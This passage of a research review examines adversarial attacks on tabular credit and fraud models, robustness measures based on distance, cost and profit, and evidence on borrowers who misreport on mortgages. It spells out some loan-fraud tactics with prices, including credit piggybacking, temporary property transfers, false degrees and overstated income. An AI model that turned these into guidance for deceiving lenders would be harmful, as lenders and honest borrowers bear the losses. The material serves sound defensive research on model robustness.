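It first mines denial constraints, each of which lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. In lending, one such constraint would be that no two loans can have the same rate and term while one has the larger amount and the smaller instalment. A program can discover this rule without knowing the loan formula, but the rule is looser. If the data contain loans of $11,000 and $13,000 at the applicant's rate and term, with instalments of $372.38 and $440.09, the rule allows any instalment between those two instalments for her $12,000 loan, while the formula allows only $406.24.

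Comparing each attacked record with every training record under thousands of constraints would take too long, so Ben-Tov and colleagues rank the constraints, keep the best 5,000, and pair each of these with one training record.

TabPGD is a version of PGD for tables. It scales each step to the feature's range and rounds whole-number features. For categorical features, it adds up each category's gradients over successive steps and selects the category with the largest total. A loan's purpose can therefore switch from "car" to "debt consolidation" after several steps, whereas the simpler repair would keep returning it to "car". An optional stage reduces the number of fields that change by rerunning the attack, each time freezing the feature that contributes least.

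In its last stage, CaFA repairs the record with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, in this case all the chosen rules. CaFA lets the solver change some features, starting with the least constrained, and holds the rest fixed. A binary search keeps the number of changeable features small, since each further change could undo the flip in the model's prediction.

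Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test CaFA on lending data. The closest dataset they used comes from a bank's marketing campaign and records which clients bought a service. Other researchers have since used CaFA, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses it for its attacks on tabular data.

### Knowledge, guarantees and cost

| Attack | What it needs | What the repair or final check ensures | Running cost |
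|---|---|---|---|
| CoEvA2 | Model's probabilities, written rules, four weights | Returned records obey the rules | About nine minutes per request |
| MoEvA2 | Model's probabilities, written rules | Successes obey the rules and the budget | 49 to 124 seconds per LCLD network |
| C-PGD | Gradients, rules in penalty form | Repair covers some rules, and a final check must cover the rest | No comparable timing |
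| CAPGD | Gradients, written rules | Repair covers equations, and a final check must cover the rest | 1 to 5 seconds per LCLD network |
| CAA | Gradients, probabilities, written rules | Successes obey the rules and the budget | 10 to 83 seconds per LCLD network |
| CaFA | Gradients, sample data for mining | A successful repair obeys the chosen rules, but the decision may flip back | Close to plain PGD, plus mining beforehand |

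Simonetto and colleagues measured the LCLD timings by attacking five networks on the same hardware. CAA saved the most time where CAPGD had already found most of the attacks. On the network-traffic data, where CAPGD found none, CAA took slightly longer than MoEvA2 alone.

None of these methods is guaranteed to find a feasible attack when one exists. Only two of them, CoEvA2 and MoEvA2, can attack the bank's random forest directly.

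### When a search finds nothing

A valid attack puts an upper bound on the constrained distance. If a search finds no valid attack, the distance may be infinite, or the search may have missed one.

Researchers have often seen searches miss attacks. On the network-traffic data, MoEvA2 found successful attacks on a neural network in 13 per cent of cases after 100 generations, 99 per cent after 500 and all of them after 1,000. Anyone who had stopped at 100 would have called the network fairly robust. In the 2024 tests, another network on the same data classified 94 per cent of its test cases correctly under CAA, but fewer than 40 per cent when the search ran twice as long.

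Every attack allowed under a budget of 1 is also allowed under a budget of 5, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Yet one LCLD network's measured robust accuracy under CAA rose from 38.5 to 48.9 per cent when the budget grew. The model had not changed, so the search at the larger budget must have missed attacks that it had found at the smaller one.

A weak search can make the rules look like a defence. Earlier research on phishing detection reported that at most 60 per cent of attacks succeeded under one set of mined rules, and concluded that such rules make models harder to attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6 per cent in the same setting. Ghamizi and colleagues claim only what their result supports. After they retrained the bank's model on attacked requests, CoEvA2 found no successful attacks, and they describe the system as immune to "our attack".

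An exact solver could show whether a valid attack on a tree model exists, if it finished. Ghamizi and colleagues tried the method of Kantchelian and colleagues on the HELOC data, with simple rules that involved at most two features each. After 20 hours, it had found no valid attacks. They attribute this to the solver's limits, so the result doesn't show whether the model was safe. Some lending rules, however, need not make the problem much harder. If the rate and term are fixed, the instalment is the loan amount times a constant, which a linear programme can include directly.

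A certified lower bound on the unconstrained distance can also prove that no feasible change smaller than the bound alters the model's decision, since the bound covers all changes. If we have neither a successful feasible attack nor a large enough certified bound, we don't know whether a feasible change could alter the decision.

### Legal but implausible applications

Written rules can allow applications that a lender might not believe. The LCLD bounds allow any income up to the largest in the training data. If the applicant who earns $64,000 claims that maximum, and the attack adjusts her debt-to-income ratio to match, her record passes both rules. A loan officer would probably question the claim. If so, counting the attack as feasible overstates the model's fragility in practice.

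Nobody can write a rule for every combination of values that would look odd. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) instead try to keep attacks within the distribution of the data. They train a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses each record into a code of 8 or 16 numbers and a second rebuilds the record from that code. The attack changes the code, and the second network turns the result back into a record. That network has learned how features vary together, so a large rise in income should bring changes in related fields. It also chooses one value for each categorical field, which avoids fractional category values.

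He and colleagues then test whether each result is an outlier by measuring its distance from the centre of the training data's codes, adjusted for how much the codes vary in each direction. The in-distribution success rate is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of results that are not outliers. On a phishing dataset, FGSM fooled a neural network 94.6 per cent of the time, but every result was an outlier, so its in-distribution rate was zero. The autoencoder attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time and 17.8 per cent of its results were outliers, so its in-distribution rate was 80.6 per cent.

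The contrast is large, but the test favours the new method because the autoencoder that generates the attacks also defines what counts as normal. The test may also flag too few records because, as printed, it compares the distance with a cut-off meant for the squared distance. With a code of eight numbers, it would flag a record only at a distance above 15.5, whereas the standard test would flag one above 3.9.

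The German credit dataset is so small that the autoencoder rebuilt only 74 per cent of its categorical values correctly. Attacks on this dataset rarely succeeded, which He and colleagues attribute to the poor reconstruction rather than to robust models. The method also does not hold immutable features fixed, and a rebuilt instalment would only approximately match the loan formula. A lender would have to add both kinds of constraint before the results showed which changes an applicant could make.

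AURORA takes a milder approach and gives implausible records less weight. Silva and colleagues set a threshold distance for each dataset and count results within it in full. Beyond it, the weight falls to a tenth at twice the threshold and keeps falling, but never reaches zero. The threshold is generous because it allows 2 for each categorical field, which is enough to change all of them, plus the medians of the numeric fields. The extra penalty for broken one-hot codes applies only beyond the threshold, so an invalid record close to the original can still count in full. Anyone who doesn't consider an invalid record an attack would have to set its weight to zero.

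Whether implausible applications should count depends on what the lender does with them. The bank's overdraft system approves requests without human review, so an odd but legal request could be approved. If a lender screens for outliers or sends unusual files to an officer, it has good reason to count only attacks that look ordinary. Otherwise, that restriction would leave out attacks that work.

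### Rare but real applicants

Mined rules can err in the other direction and exclude people who exist. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this on the bank marketing data. They counted how many genuine test records satisfied all the rules, and how many records the rules caught after the team had deliberately corrupted them:

| Mined constraints | Genuine records accepted | Corrupted records caught |
|---|---|---|
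| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the middle set, which has the best balance by their measure but rejects nearly 12 per cent of real clients. On a census dataset, their chosen rules rejected about 15 per cent. Each constraint may fail for up to 1 per cent of the training records, and these exceptions add up across thousands of constraints.

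Even the handwritten rules used as the standard for corrupting records have exceptions. One rule requires every student to be single and no older than 35, and 0.2 per cent of the bank's clients break it. A married 40-year-old student is unusual, but she can apply for a loan, and no lender's software would reject her record as impossible.

Such exclusions could hide real weaknesses in a credit model. Models train on few examples of rare applicants and may be easier to fool in those cases. If the rules forbid the region where those applicants lie, the attack can't search it, and the constrained distance comes out too large. This overstates the model's robustness, whereas the unconstrained distance errs on the safe side by understating it.

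The mined rules also did not make attacks easier to carry out in the one practical trial. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages and tried to edit them by hand to match the attacked records. Up to about 55 per cent of the pages evaded the detector, but adding the mined rules brought no improvement over changing fewer features. The rules captured coarse relations, such as that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between different types of link. Eleven pages are a small sample, and loan applications may behave differently. The closest equivalent in the overdraft study was a check by the bank, which verified many of the requests that CoEvA2 produced.

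A lender can test mined rules against its own files before using them in an attack. If applications it has already processed break a rule, the lender's software evidently doesn't enforce that rule, so a fraudster doesn't have to obey it.

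## The case for measuring cost and gain instead of distance

An applicant can satisfy every rule in the lender's software and still lose money by cheating. False documents cost money, getting caught costs more, and a small loan may not cover either. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) therefore object to measuring fragility by distance, even when the search covers only feasible changes. They argue that cost limits an attacker, who will weigh it against her potential gain. Robust accuracy also treats all failures alike, so wrongly approving a $500 loan counts as much as wrongly approving a $50,000 one.

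The idea of measuring cost and gain predates the use of distance norms. In 2005, researchers studying evasion were already looking for the lowest-cost change that would fool a classifier, but most researchers dropped this approach once the field turned mainly to attacks on image models.

### Prices, budgets and profit

Kireev and colleagues replace the norm with a cost function c(x, x′), the price of turning application x into application x′. It is zero only if nothing changes. Raising a field may cost more than lowering it, categories can have prices just as numbers do, and the total is the sum over all the changed fields. An attacker with a fixed budget succeeds if

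c(x, x′) ≤ ε and the decision flips,

where ε is now a sum of money. The second version of the model adds the gain g, which is what the attacker receives if the attack works. Her profit, or utility, is

u = g − c(x, x′),

and she goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ. If the gain for a given application is fixed, this amounts to giving each applicant a budget of her own, ε(x) = g(x) − τ. With a margin of $1,000, someone applying for $6,000 would spend up to $5,000 on the attack, and someone applying for $30,000 would spend up to $29,000.

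Kireev and colleagues set prices for changes to an application in their credit experiment. Changing the hour or weekday of the application costs 10 cents, a new phone number costs $10, and a change in recorded car or property ownership costs $100, assuming the owner can transfer the asset temporarily and take it back. A false degree costs $1,000, and each extra dollar of income costs a dollar.

The cost model for credit scores from outside agencies is based on credit piggybacking, in which someone with a good credit record shares an account with a stranger for a fee. Each round costs $10,000 and moves the buyer's score halfway to the maximum of 1. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as a rise from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first is five times as large, so multiplying the change in score by a fixed factor can't reproduce these costs.

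### When the nearest change loses money

Suppose a lender approves an application when

4s + 1.5h ≥ 3,

where s is an outside credit score from 0 to 1 and h is 1 for people who own property and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with a score of 0.5 and no property has a total of 2, so the lender rejects her. She can raise her score to 0.75, or she can have a relative put a flat in her name for a month. With the prices above, and on the assumption that she never means to repay, the two options compare as follows:

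| Change | Distance | Cost | Profit on a $6,000 loan | Profit on a $30,000 loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | $10,000 | −$4,000 | $20,000 |
| Property from 0 to 1 | 1 | $100 | $5,900 | $29,900 |

The nearest feasible change costs more than the smaller loan is worth, while a change four times as far away is highly profitable. A test with a distance budget of 0.5 would find only the unprofitable change. The same rise in score also loses money for one applicant and earns it for another because their loans differ in size.

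Detection fits into the same sum. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from being caught. If the applicant would forfeit the $6,000 loan and a further $10,000, and the chance of detection is p, the property transfer yields

6,000(1 − p) − 10,000p − 100.

The attacker's expected profit is positive as long as p is below about 37 per cent. If a lender raised its detection rate from 30 to 40 per cent, an expected profit of $1,100 would become an expected loss of $500. The model's decision boundary would not move, so neither the unconstrained nor the constrained distance would change.

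### The attack and defence on loan applications

Kireev and colleagues look for profitable changes by treating every feasible application as a point in a network and linking any two that differ in one field. Their attack, Universal Greedy, starts from the real application and tries each single-field change. It keeps the change that raises the model's score most per dollar, and repeats until the decision flips or the budget is spent. In the example, the property transfer adds 1.5 to the score for $100 and the piggybacking adds 1 for $10,000, so the attack picks the transfer. Because it needs only the model's scores, the attack also works on boosted trees.

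A greedy search can miss the cheapest attack. On a card-fraud dataset, the team compared it with an exhaustive search. The median excess cost was zero and the average attack cost 1.8 times the minimum, but a few cost more than 100 times the minimum. The cost of the attack that a greedy search finds is therefore an upper bound on the minimum cost, just as an ordinary attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

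The defence is a form of adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples with their correct labels. Universal Greedy is too slow to generate thousands of these examples, so the defence uses projected gradient descent with an L1 budget weighted by each field's price. In the cost-bounded version, every example has the same budget. In the utility-bounded version, an example's budget is its gain minus τ, or zero if that is negative, so training concentrates on the loans from which an attacker would gain most.

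The credit data, HomeCredit, cover about 300,000 home-loan applicants. The models use 33 features, of which the attacker can change 28, and the attacker's gain is the amount of credit. Attacks with fixed budgets of up to $10,000 brought average profits of between $400,000 and $600,000. The cost of changing features therefore hardly restrains attackers. Almost any change that flips the decision is profitable, and attacks differ mainly in the size of the loan.

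That may explain how the defences fared. Cost-bounded training worked against attackers with the budget it assumed, but it did little against attackers who sought profit. At one setting, it even increased their profits. A uniform budget protects a small loan as strongly as a huge one. Utility-bounded training reduced both kinds of attack. Even with τ at $1 million, which leaves smaller loans unprotected in training, the attack success rate fell by 40 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

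However, the undefended models were only 68.0 per cent accurate, against 50.1 per cent for guessing, and logistic regression did so poorly that the team left it out. A model that ignored all 28 changeable fields, and so could not be attacked through them, scored 55.6 per cent. Most of the models' improvement over guessing therefore came from fields that the attacker was allowed to change.

Two assumptions about gain also limit where the profit figures apply. The first is that the attacker keeps the whole loan. This is true of a fraudster who disappears, but an applicant who exaggerates her income and then repays gains far less. On the $12,000 loan described earlier, an interest rate three percentage points lower would save about $620 over three years. The second is that the gain is fixed, although applicants choose how much to ask for. When Kireev and colleagues let attackers change the transaction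 amount in the card-fraud data, utility-bounded training still helped, but stricter settings no longer gave reliably better protection.

### How noticeable a change is

Other researchers have tried to improve on plain distance by asking whether a change would catch a reviewer's eye. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, imagine a bank customer who fills in false information after a rejection. An expert who checks the file will look hardest at the fields that matter for credit, such as income, so the customer should leave those alone and alter the trivial ones. They measure noticeability as

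‖r ⊙ v‖,

which means that each field's change r is multiplied by its importance v before the norm is taken. If income has a weight of 0.9 and number of pets a weight of 0.1, a change of 0.1 in income counts as 0.09, while a change of 0.5 in pets counts as only 0.05.

Their attack, LowProFool, uses gradient descent to push the application towards approval while keeping this weighted norm small. On 250 test cases from each of four credit datasets, it took longer routes than DeepFool but less noticeable ones:

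| Dataset | Plain distance, LowProFool | Plain distance, DeepFool | Weighted, LowProFool | Weighted, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.344 | 0.210 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Credit card default | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 0.124 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

LowProFool succeeded in 86 to 97 per cent of cases, and DeepFool in nearly all. The results show that credit models often react to fields that correlate only weakly with default. No loan officer took part, so the results don't show whether one would overlook the changes. Ballet and colleagues drop unordered categories and use each field's correlation with the outcome in place of an expert's judgement, although an address that barely correlates with default may still be the first thing a lender verifies.

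Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, reject the advice to avoid important fields. Their attack ranks the fields by importance and moves the top few towards the average of the target class. It succeeded 94 per cent of the time on four phishing datasets and one census-income dataset. When the team had to build working web pages, the success rate fell to 13 per cent according to the abstract, or 52 per cent according to the introduction.

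The two teams disagree largely because they have different reviewers in mind. A phisher can hide extra links in a page's code, where the victim never looks, so altering an important field carries no risk of being noticed. A loan officer reads the income line and might notice a false figure. But when approval is automatic, as in the overdraft system, no officer reads the application, so the phisher's reasoning applies to lending too.

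He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, argue that one number can't capture noticeability and propose seven properties:

- proximity, the ordinary distance from the original;
- sparsity, the number of fields changed;
- deviation, a distance that takes account of how the fields vary together;
- sensitivity, which penalises changes to fields that normally vary little;
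- immutability, whether fixed fields stay fixed;
- feasibility, whether values stay within realistic ranges;
- feature interdependency, whether linked fields still agree.

They tested five attacks on five datasets, including German Credit, and found that the attacks that succeeded most often tended to be easier to notice. LowProFool did worst of the three attacks that look for a minimal change. That comparison covers only two medical datasets, because LowProFool can't handle categorical fields, and none of the seven properties weights changes by the importance of the field, which is the measure LowProFool is designed to minimise. Still, one of its attacks on a diabetes model raised a patient's glucose from 86 to 199 and her body mass index from 30 to 67. Those were the model's two most influential fields, so this attack also failed by LowProFool's own standard.

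The published counts of how often attacks altered two immutable fields in German Credit are identical to those for a dataset on reoffending. This suggests a copying error, so the evidence on German Credit is weaker than it looks.

The later benchmark, *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), keeps only the first four properties, which a program can compute without knowing what the columns mean, and leaves out the three that depend on a lender's rules. It covers eleven datasets, none of them about lending. On census data, nearly all the adversarial examples from FGSM and PGD were outliers, compared with 14 to 34 per cent of those from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

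In a cost-and-gain analysis, all seven properties can serve as clues to the chance of detection, but on their own they lack a common unit. They don't establish whether an attack that changes two fields by a lot is a greater threat than one that changes six by a little. Estimating how often each attack would be caught, and what that would cost the applicant, would settle the question.

### Gaming and improvement

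Research on strategic classification starts from the same calculation but doesn't assume that the applicant is an adversary. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, set out the usual model, which draws on a 2016 paper by Hardt and three other co-authors. A person with features x faces a decision rule f and chooses the action a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

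the benefit of the decision minus the cost of the change. The lender knows that applicants will respond in this way and picks its rule accordingly. As Kireev and colleagues point out, most of this work gives every approval the same value, so it has costs but no large and small loans.

Suppose a borrower with a true score of at least 600 is an acceptable risk, and borrowers will pay to inflate their scores by up to 40 points. If the lender sets its cut-off at 640, a borrower whose true score is 590 can't reach it, but one whose true score is 610 has to buy 30 points to get a loan she already deserved. Miller and colleagues warn that rules which treat every adaptation as cheating can be too conservative and impose costs of this kind.

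Some adaptations aren't cheating at all. An applicant who pays off her cards may really become less likely to default. Miller and colleagues call a response gaming if it changes the prediction but leaves the true outcome as it was, and improvement if it changes both. For a whole population, they define the improvement that a rule brings about as

I(f) = average outcome after people respond − average outcome before.

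If 80 per cent of applicants would have repaid before the rule and 84 per cent would repay after adapting to it, I(f) is 0.04.

Distance is an unreliable measure of fragility because the same movement in the data can occur with or without a real improvement in the applicant's finances. Suppose an applicant owes $6,000 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000, a utilisation of 60 per cent. Under the two-feature model used earlier, she needs to reduce it to 35 per cent to be approved. She can repay $2,500, or she can persuade her card companies to raise her limits to about $17,100. Both routes lead to the same row of data, 0.25 from where she started. If repayment makes her a good risk, approving her is correct, but with higher limits she still owes $6,000.

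The standard definition of an adversarial example compares the new decision with the old label, so it counts both cases as errors. A short distance may therefore mean that a model is easy to fool, or that it responds to debt repayment as a credit model should. A model whose decisions never changed when people repaid debt would look very robust but would be useless to a lender.

Measuring cost and gain doesn't remove this problem. Kireev and colleagues deliberately drop the requirement that the true class stay the same, and count any feasible, affordable change that flips the model's decision as a threat. They price each extra dollar of income at one dollar, which looks more like the cost of actually having the money than of typing a larger number. An applicant who really earned more and became a safer borrower would appear in their results as a successful attacker.

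Costs help predict which response a rule will produce. Miller and colleagues show that a lender relying on an outside credit score can encourage improvement as well as gaming, even though the score itself doesn't cause anyone to repay. Rewarding a higher score improves repayment if paying bills on time is the least costly way to raise it, but encourages piggybacking if that costs less. The researchers also prove that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect. Past loan records show that low utilisation and repayment go together, but they don't by themselves show what happens when someone lowers her utilisation on purpose.

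### Uncertain and unequal costs

One objection to measuring cost is that nobody knows the prices. Kireev and colleagues took some of theirs from darknet markets, but chose $1,000 for a false degree and $10,000 for piggybacking as examples. They say the main limitation of their work is the need to estimate costs, budgets and gains. When they trained a model for a budget of $10 and attacked it with $1,000, the attacker made a high profit. Field evidence on misreporting can narrow the estimates, but prices also vary from person to person, since someone with a cousin in a payroll office may get a false payslip for free.

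Without price data, researchers tend to define cost as distance. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) opens with a credit-scoring example, but two of the four kinds of manipulation it tests define cost this way. Its method gives a pretrained model pairs of records, from before and after manipulation, so that the model can allow for such changes in new cases. The method still beat the unmodified model when the real manipulation differed from the kind in the examples, which suggests that a rough cost model can be better than none. But Lv and colleagues warn that a wrong cost model, or unequal access to information about the decision rule, may lead to unfair decisions.

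Kireev and colleagues argue that a lender needs only a lower bound on prices, not exact ones, because a model that withstands attackers who pay $50 for a document also withstands those who pay $500. This works as long as the bound is above zero. If an applicant's cousin provides the document for free, the bound is zero, and the lender must again work out which changes are feasible at all.

Distance measures also make assumptions about how hard each feature is to change. On the Lending Club data, min-max scaling sets an exchange rate between loan amount and income that is hard to defend as an estimate of effort. If a lender guesses the costs in dollars instead, it can at least check how much its conclusions depend on those guesses. In the earlier example, the property transfer is profitable on a $6,000 loan if it costs less than $6,000, so the conclusion is the same whether it costs $100 or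 $1,000. But the conclusion about piggybacking reverses if a round costs $5,000 instead of $10,000.

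## Which changes to a loan application are plausible

Counting only feasible changes, or estimating their cost, requires first deciding what an applicant can do to each field. The table covers a consumer loan application like Lending Club's and describes common practice at online lenders in the United States. Lenders differ most in how much they check.

| Field | Who supplies it, and what the lender checks | How an applicant can move it | What has to move with it |
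|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Applicant; the lender may ask for payslips, tax records or bank data | Misstates it at once, or earns more over months | Debt-to-income and loan-to-income ratios |
| Employment | Applicant; the lender may call the employer | Misstates it at once; true length of service grows a month at a time | Often income |
| Purpose | Applicant; few lenders check | Picks another category at once | The other purpose columns |
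| Amount | Applicant, within the lender's limits | Raises or lowers it at once | Instalment, loan-to-income ratio, sometimes the rate |
| Term | Applicant, from the terms on offer | Switches at once | Instalment, usually the rate |
| Home ownership | Applicant; property records can confirm it | Misstates it at once, or buys or sells over months | Mortgage accounts, housing costs |
| Postcode | Applicant; the lender can compare it with the bureau file | Misstates it at once, or moves house over weeks | Sometimes home ownership |
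| Revolving balance | Card companies, through the bureau | Repays or spends; the file usually follows within a month or so | Utilisation |
| Utilisation | Bureau or lender, from balances and limits | Repays, or obtains higher limits, over a month or two | Balance or total limit |
| Delinquencies | Creditors, through the bureau | Adds one by missing payments; loses one only when it expires or the bureau corrects the file | Time since the last delinquency |
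| Account age | Creditors, through the bureau | Waits, a month at a time | Average age of all accounts |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Lender, by arithmetic | Misstates income, earns more or pays off debt | Income or monthly debts |
| Grade | Lender | Only through other fields | Interest rate |
| Interest rate | Lender | Only through other fields | Instalment |

The applicant doesn't fill in the last three fields, but what she enters elsewhere can change all three. A researcher who marks them as immutable is right that she doesn't fill them in, but it is a mistake for the test to keep their values fixed when she changes her other entries.

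Plausibility also depends on how quickly a credit file can change. An applicant with enough cash can pay off a card in an afternoon, but the lender won't see the lower balance until the card company next reports to the bureau. A missed payment appears on the file fairly quickly, but most stay on an American credit file for seven years. A researcher who lets an attack lower the number of delinquencies is therefore assuming either a long wait or a correction by the bureau.

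A field that the applicant supplies may still be hard to falsify if the lender checks it. The Lending Club data include a column that records whether the company verified the borrower's income. Niewzwaag and colleagues keep this column as an input and hold it fixed in their gradient attacks, but the attacks can raise a borrower's income even when the column shows that the company verified it.

The same team left job title and length of employment out of its models. Job title had too many different values and too many gaps, and length of employment hardly predicts repayment. Of borrowers with ten or more years in their job, 18.4 per cent failed to repay, compared with 20.7 per cent of those with less than one. An applicant could easily lie about length of employment, but the lie would not change these models' predictions.

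### Five lists of changeable fields

Researchers differ widely on which features they treat as mutable. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, lets borrowers influence the features they report themselves and fixes everything from the credit bureau or lending platform. *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024), a doctoral thesis, keeps the LCLD list described earlier. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) simulates borrowers who adapt each time a lender retrains its model.

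| Study | Data | Mutable | Immutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghamizi and colleagues | Overdraft requests at a Luxembourg bank | 16 of 46 features, names confidential | 30, including the bank's own risk level and totals over time |
| Simonetto | LCLD | Features outside Lending Club's control | 19 features |
| Niewzwaag and colleagues | Lending Club extract | Income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, utilisation, purpose, postcode | Everything else, including amount and term |
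| Zeng and colleagues | LCLD | Self-reported fields such as amount, income, purpose and term | Bureau records, platform-internal features |
| Wang and colleagues | Give Me Some Credit | Utilisation, open credit lines, real-estate loans | Everything else, including age and monthly income |

The two lists from 2026 that name Lending Club fields share only income and purpose. Wang and colleagues nearly reverse the choice made in FraudBench by letting borrowers change three figures about existing credit but not their income.

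Much of this disagreement comes from how much time the borrower has. The borrower in FraudBench is filling in a form, which doesn't change her card balances. Wang and colleagues' borrowers go through several rounds of lending, which gives them time to pay down a card or open a new account. Each list of possible changes is defensible for its own setting. The list used by Niewzwaag and colleagues is harder to match to a setting because it allows changes to card balances but not to the loan amount. An applicant with the month or so needed to change her balances would also have time to ask for a smaller loan.

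Ghamizi and colleagues consider a different attacker, a third party who can modify both the requested credit and the customer's profile. Their overdraft customer also doesn't fill in an application form. Making a payment larger than her balance triggers a request, and the bank's system then gathers the other information from about a dozen sources. The names of the mutable features are confidential, so nobody can apply the bank's list to a loan application.

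### Records that contradict themselves

Even a sensible list can produce an impossible applicant if the test changes one field without updating another that depends on it. Income and the debt-to-income ratio are the clearest example. The applicant described earlier pays $900 a month on her debts. If an attack raises her income from $64,000 to $80,000 and leaves the ratio at 16.9 per cent, the new record implies debt payments of about $1,125 a month. To submit that record, she would have to exaggerate her income and also report about $225 in monthly debt payments that she doesn't make.

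The published rules do little to prevent this. Simonetto lists nine relations for LCLD. One ties the loan-to-income ratio to the loan amount and income, but none constrains the debt-to-income ratio in this way. The lending rules that Zeng and colleagues describe cover the instalment, the number of accounts and the loan term. In the method of Niewzwaag and colleagues, income and the debt-to-income ratio can both change, and no rule links them.

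Freezing the ratio underestimates the attacker, because overstating her income would also lower the ratio. Letting the ratio move freely overestimates her. For example, to cut it from 16.9 to 12 per cent without changing her income, she would have to hide $260 of monthly payments, which is difficult when the lender reads them from a bureau file.

Card debt has the same problem. A balance of $11,181 at 54.8 per cent utilisation implies a total limit of about $20,400. If an attack lowers utilisation by ten percentage points but leaves the balance unchanged, the implied limit rises to nearly $25,000. This is possible, since card companies do raise limits, but the applicant doesn't make that decision. If she had repaid debt instead, both the balance and utilisation would have fallen.

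Interest rates are harder to handle because they depend on the lender's pricing formula, which outsiders rarely know. An applicant who switches from 36 to 60 months can expect a higher rate. On a $12,000 loan, a test that keeps her rate at 13.33 per cent gives an instalment of $275, but if the lender would charge 16.49 per cent for the longer loan, the true instalment is $295. Grades present a similar problem. When an applicant overstates her income, a lender that uses income in its grading may give her a better grade and a lower rate. If a model uses income, grade and rate as inputs, all three would then change in her favour, and a test that holds the grade fixed would miss the changes in grade and rate.

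FraudBench handles one such link well. In its strictest setting, the attack can't edit the instalment directly and instead recomputes it after each step, as CAPGD does. Researchers could treat debt-to-income the same way, using the ratio rule set out earlier.

In Wang and colleagues' simulation, each mutable feature changes in proportion to its weight in the model. This is convenient for their proofs, but it can leave a borrower with a fractional number of real-estate loans. It can also raise the number of credit lines without changing utilisation, although a new card normally adds to the total limit. They study whether repeated retraining stabilises, so these flaws matter less than they would in a test of what one applicant can do.

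### What borrowers misstate

Evidence on real misreporting comes mostly from American mortgages. *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) examines the personal assets that borrowers reported. Honest totals should fall just below a round number about as often as just above it, but significantly more fell just above. Borrowers who reported these totals were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, in a sample where the average rate was 20 per cent. Among applicants with unverified assets, the difference was more than 40 points.

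Garmaise's result is good evidence that some borrowers make small misstatements, such as rounding $98,000 up to $100,000. This gives some support to the people in the dispute over distance who worry about small changes. But it is weak evidence that misstatements are usually small, because a method that looks for clusters around round numbers can only find lies that end near one. It might miss a borrower who doubled her assets from $70,000 to $140,000.

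The delinquency figures suggest that many of the applicants who lied were poor risks and that approving them was a mistake.

In *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion*, Mian and Sufi (2015) measured exaggerated income by postcode. They subtracted the growth in average income reported to the tax authorities between 2002 and 2005 from the growth in income stated on home-purchase applications. If applicants' stated incomes rose by 20 per cent while residents' taxed incomes rose by 8 per cent, the overstatement would be 12 percentage points. Overstatement was highest in poor areas with low credit scores, where mortgage lending was also growing fastest.

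The measure compares home buyers with everyone who lives in the area, so an influx of richer buyers would produce the same gap even if nobody lied. Mian and Sufi answer this in part by showing that independent measures of mortgage fraud were also high in these postcodes. Chicago Booth's *How fraud fueled the housing boom and increased poverty* reports that growth in stated income went together with growth in taxed income from 1991 to 2007, except for nonconforming loans between 2002 and 2005, where the correlation was zero. These loans typically went to borrowers who did not have to meet the stricter requirements of government-backed mortgages. An influx of richer buyers would be unlikely to disturb the figures only where the requirements were loose.

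How easily a borrower can change her stated income seems to depend on whether the lender asks for documents. Sometimes the borrower can choose whether to provide them. In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014) studied mortgages from a large national bank between 2004 and 2008 and linked loans with little documentation to falsified borrower information. According to *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market*, most of the extra risk in such loans came from borrowers who could have proved their income but chose not to, and these borrowers were more likely to inflate it. A test that varies income but holds its verification status fixed leaves out this choice.

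People other than borrowers also falsify loan data. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, examined what intermediaries disclosed when they sold mortgages on. In 7 to 14 per cent of the loans, the disclosures gave false information about the borrower's housing equity, and these loans defaulted at a rate 70 per cent higher than similar loans. The false information probably entered late in the chain of sales. An investor who scored those loans would have received altered records even if every applicant had been truthful.

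Mortgages are larger than typical personal loans and usually involve more paperwork and more people, so the rates and sizes of these misstatements don't carry over directly to personal loans. The loans in these studies also date from before generative AI could produce a convincing payslip, so verification may now protect lenders less than it did then if they only look at documents. Lenders that get income data directly from a bank or payroll company don't depend on the applicant's documents.

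Tests of attacks on Lending Club data start from the income the borrower claimed, which in many cases the company didn't verify. Some of those incomes are presumably exaggerated already. Adding $16,000 to an exaggerated income measures the effect of a second exaggeration on a model trained on a mixture of honest and inflated incomes.

### Buying a credit history

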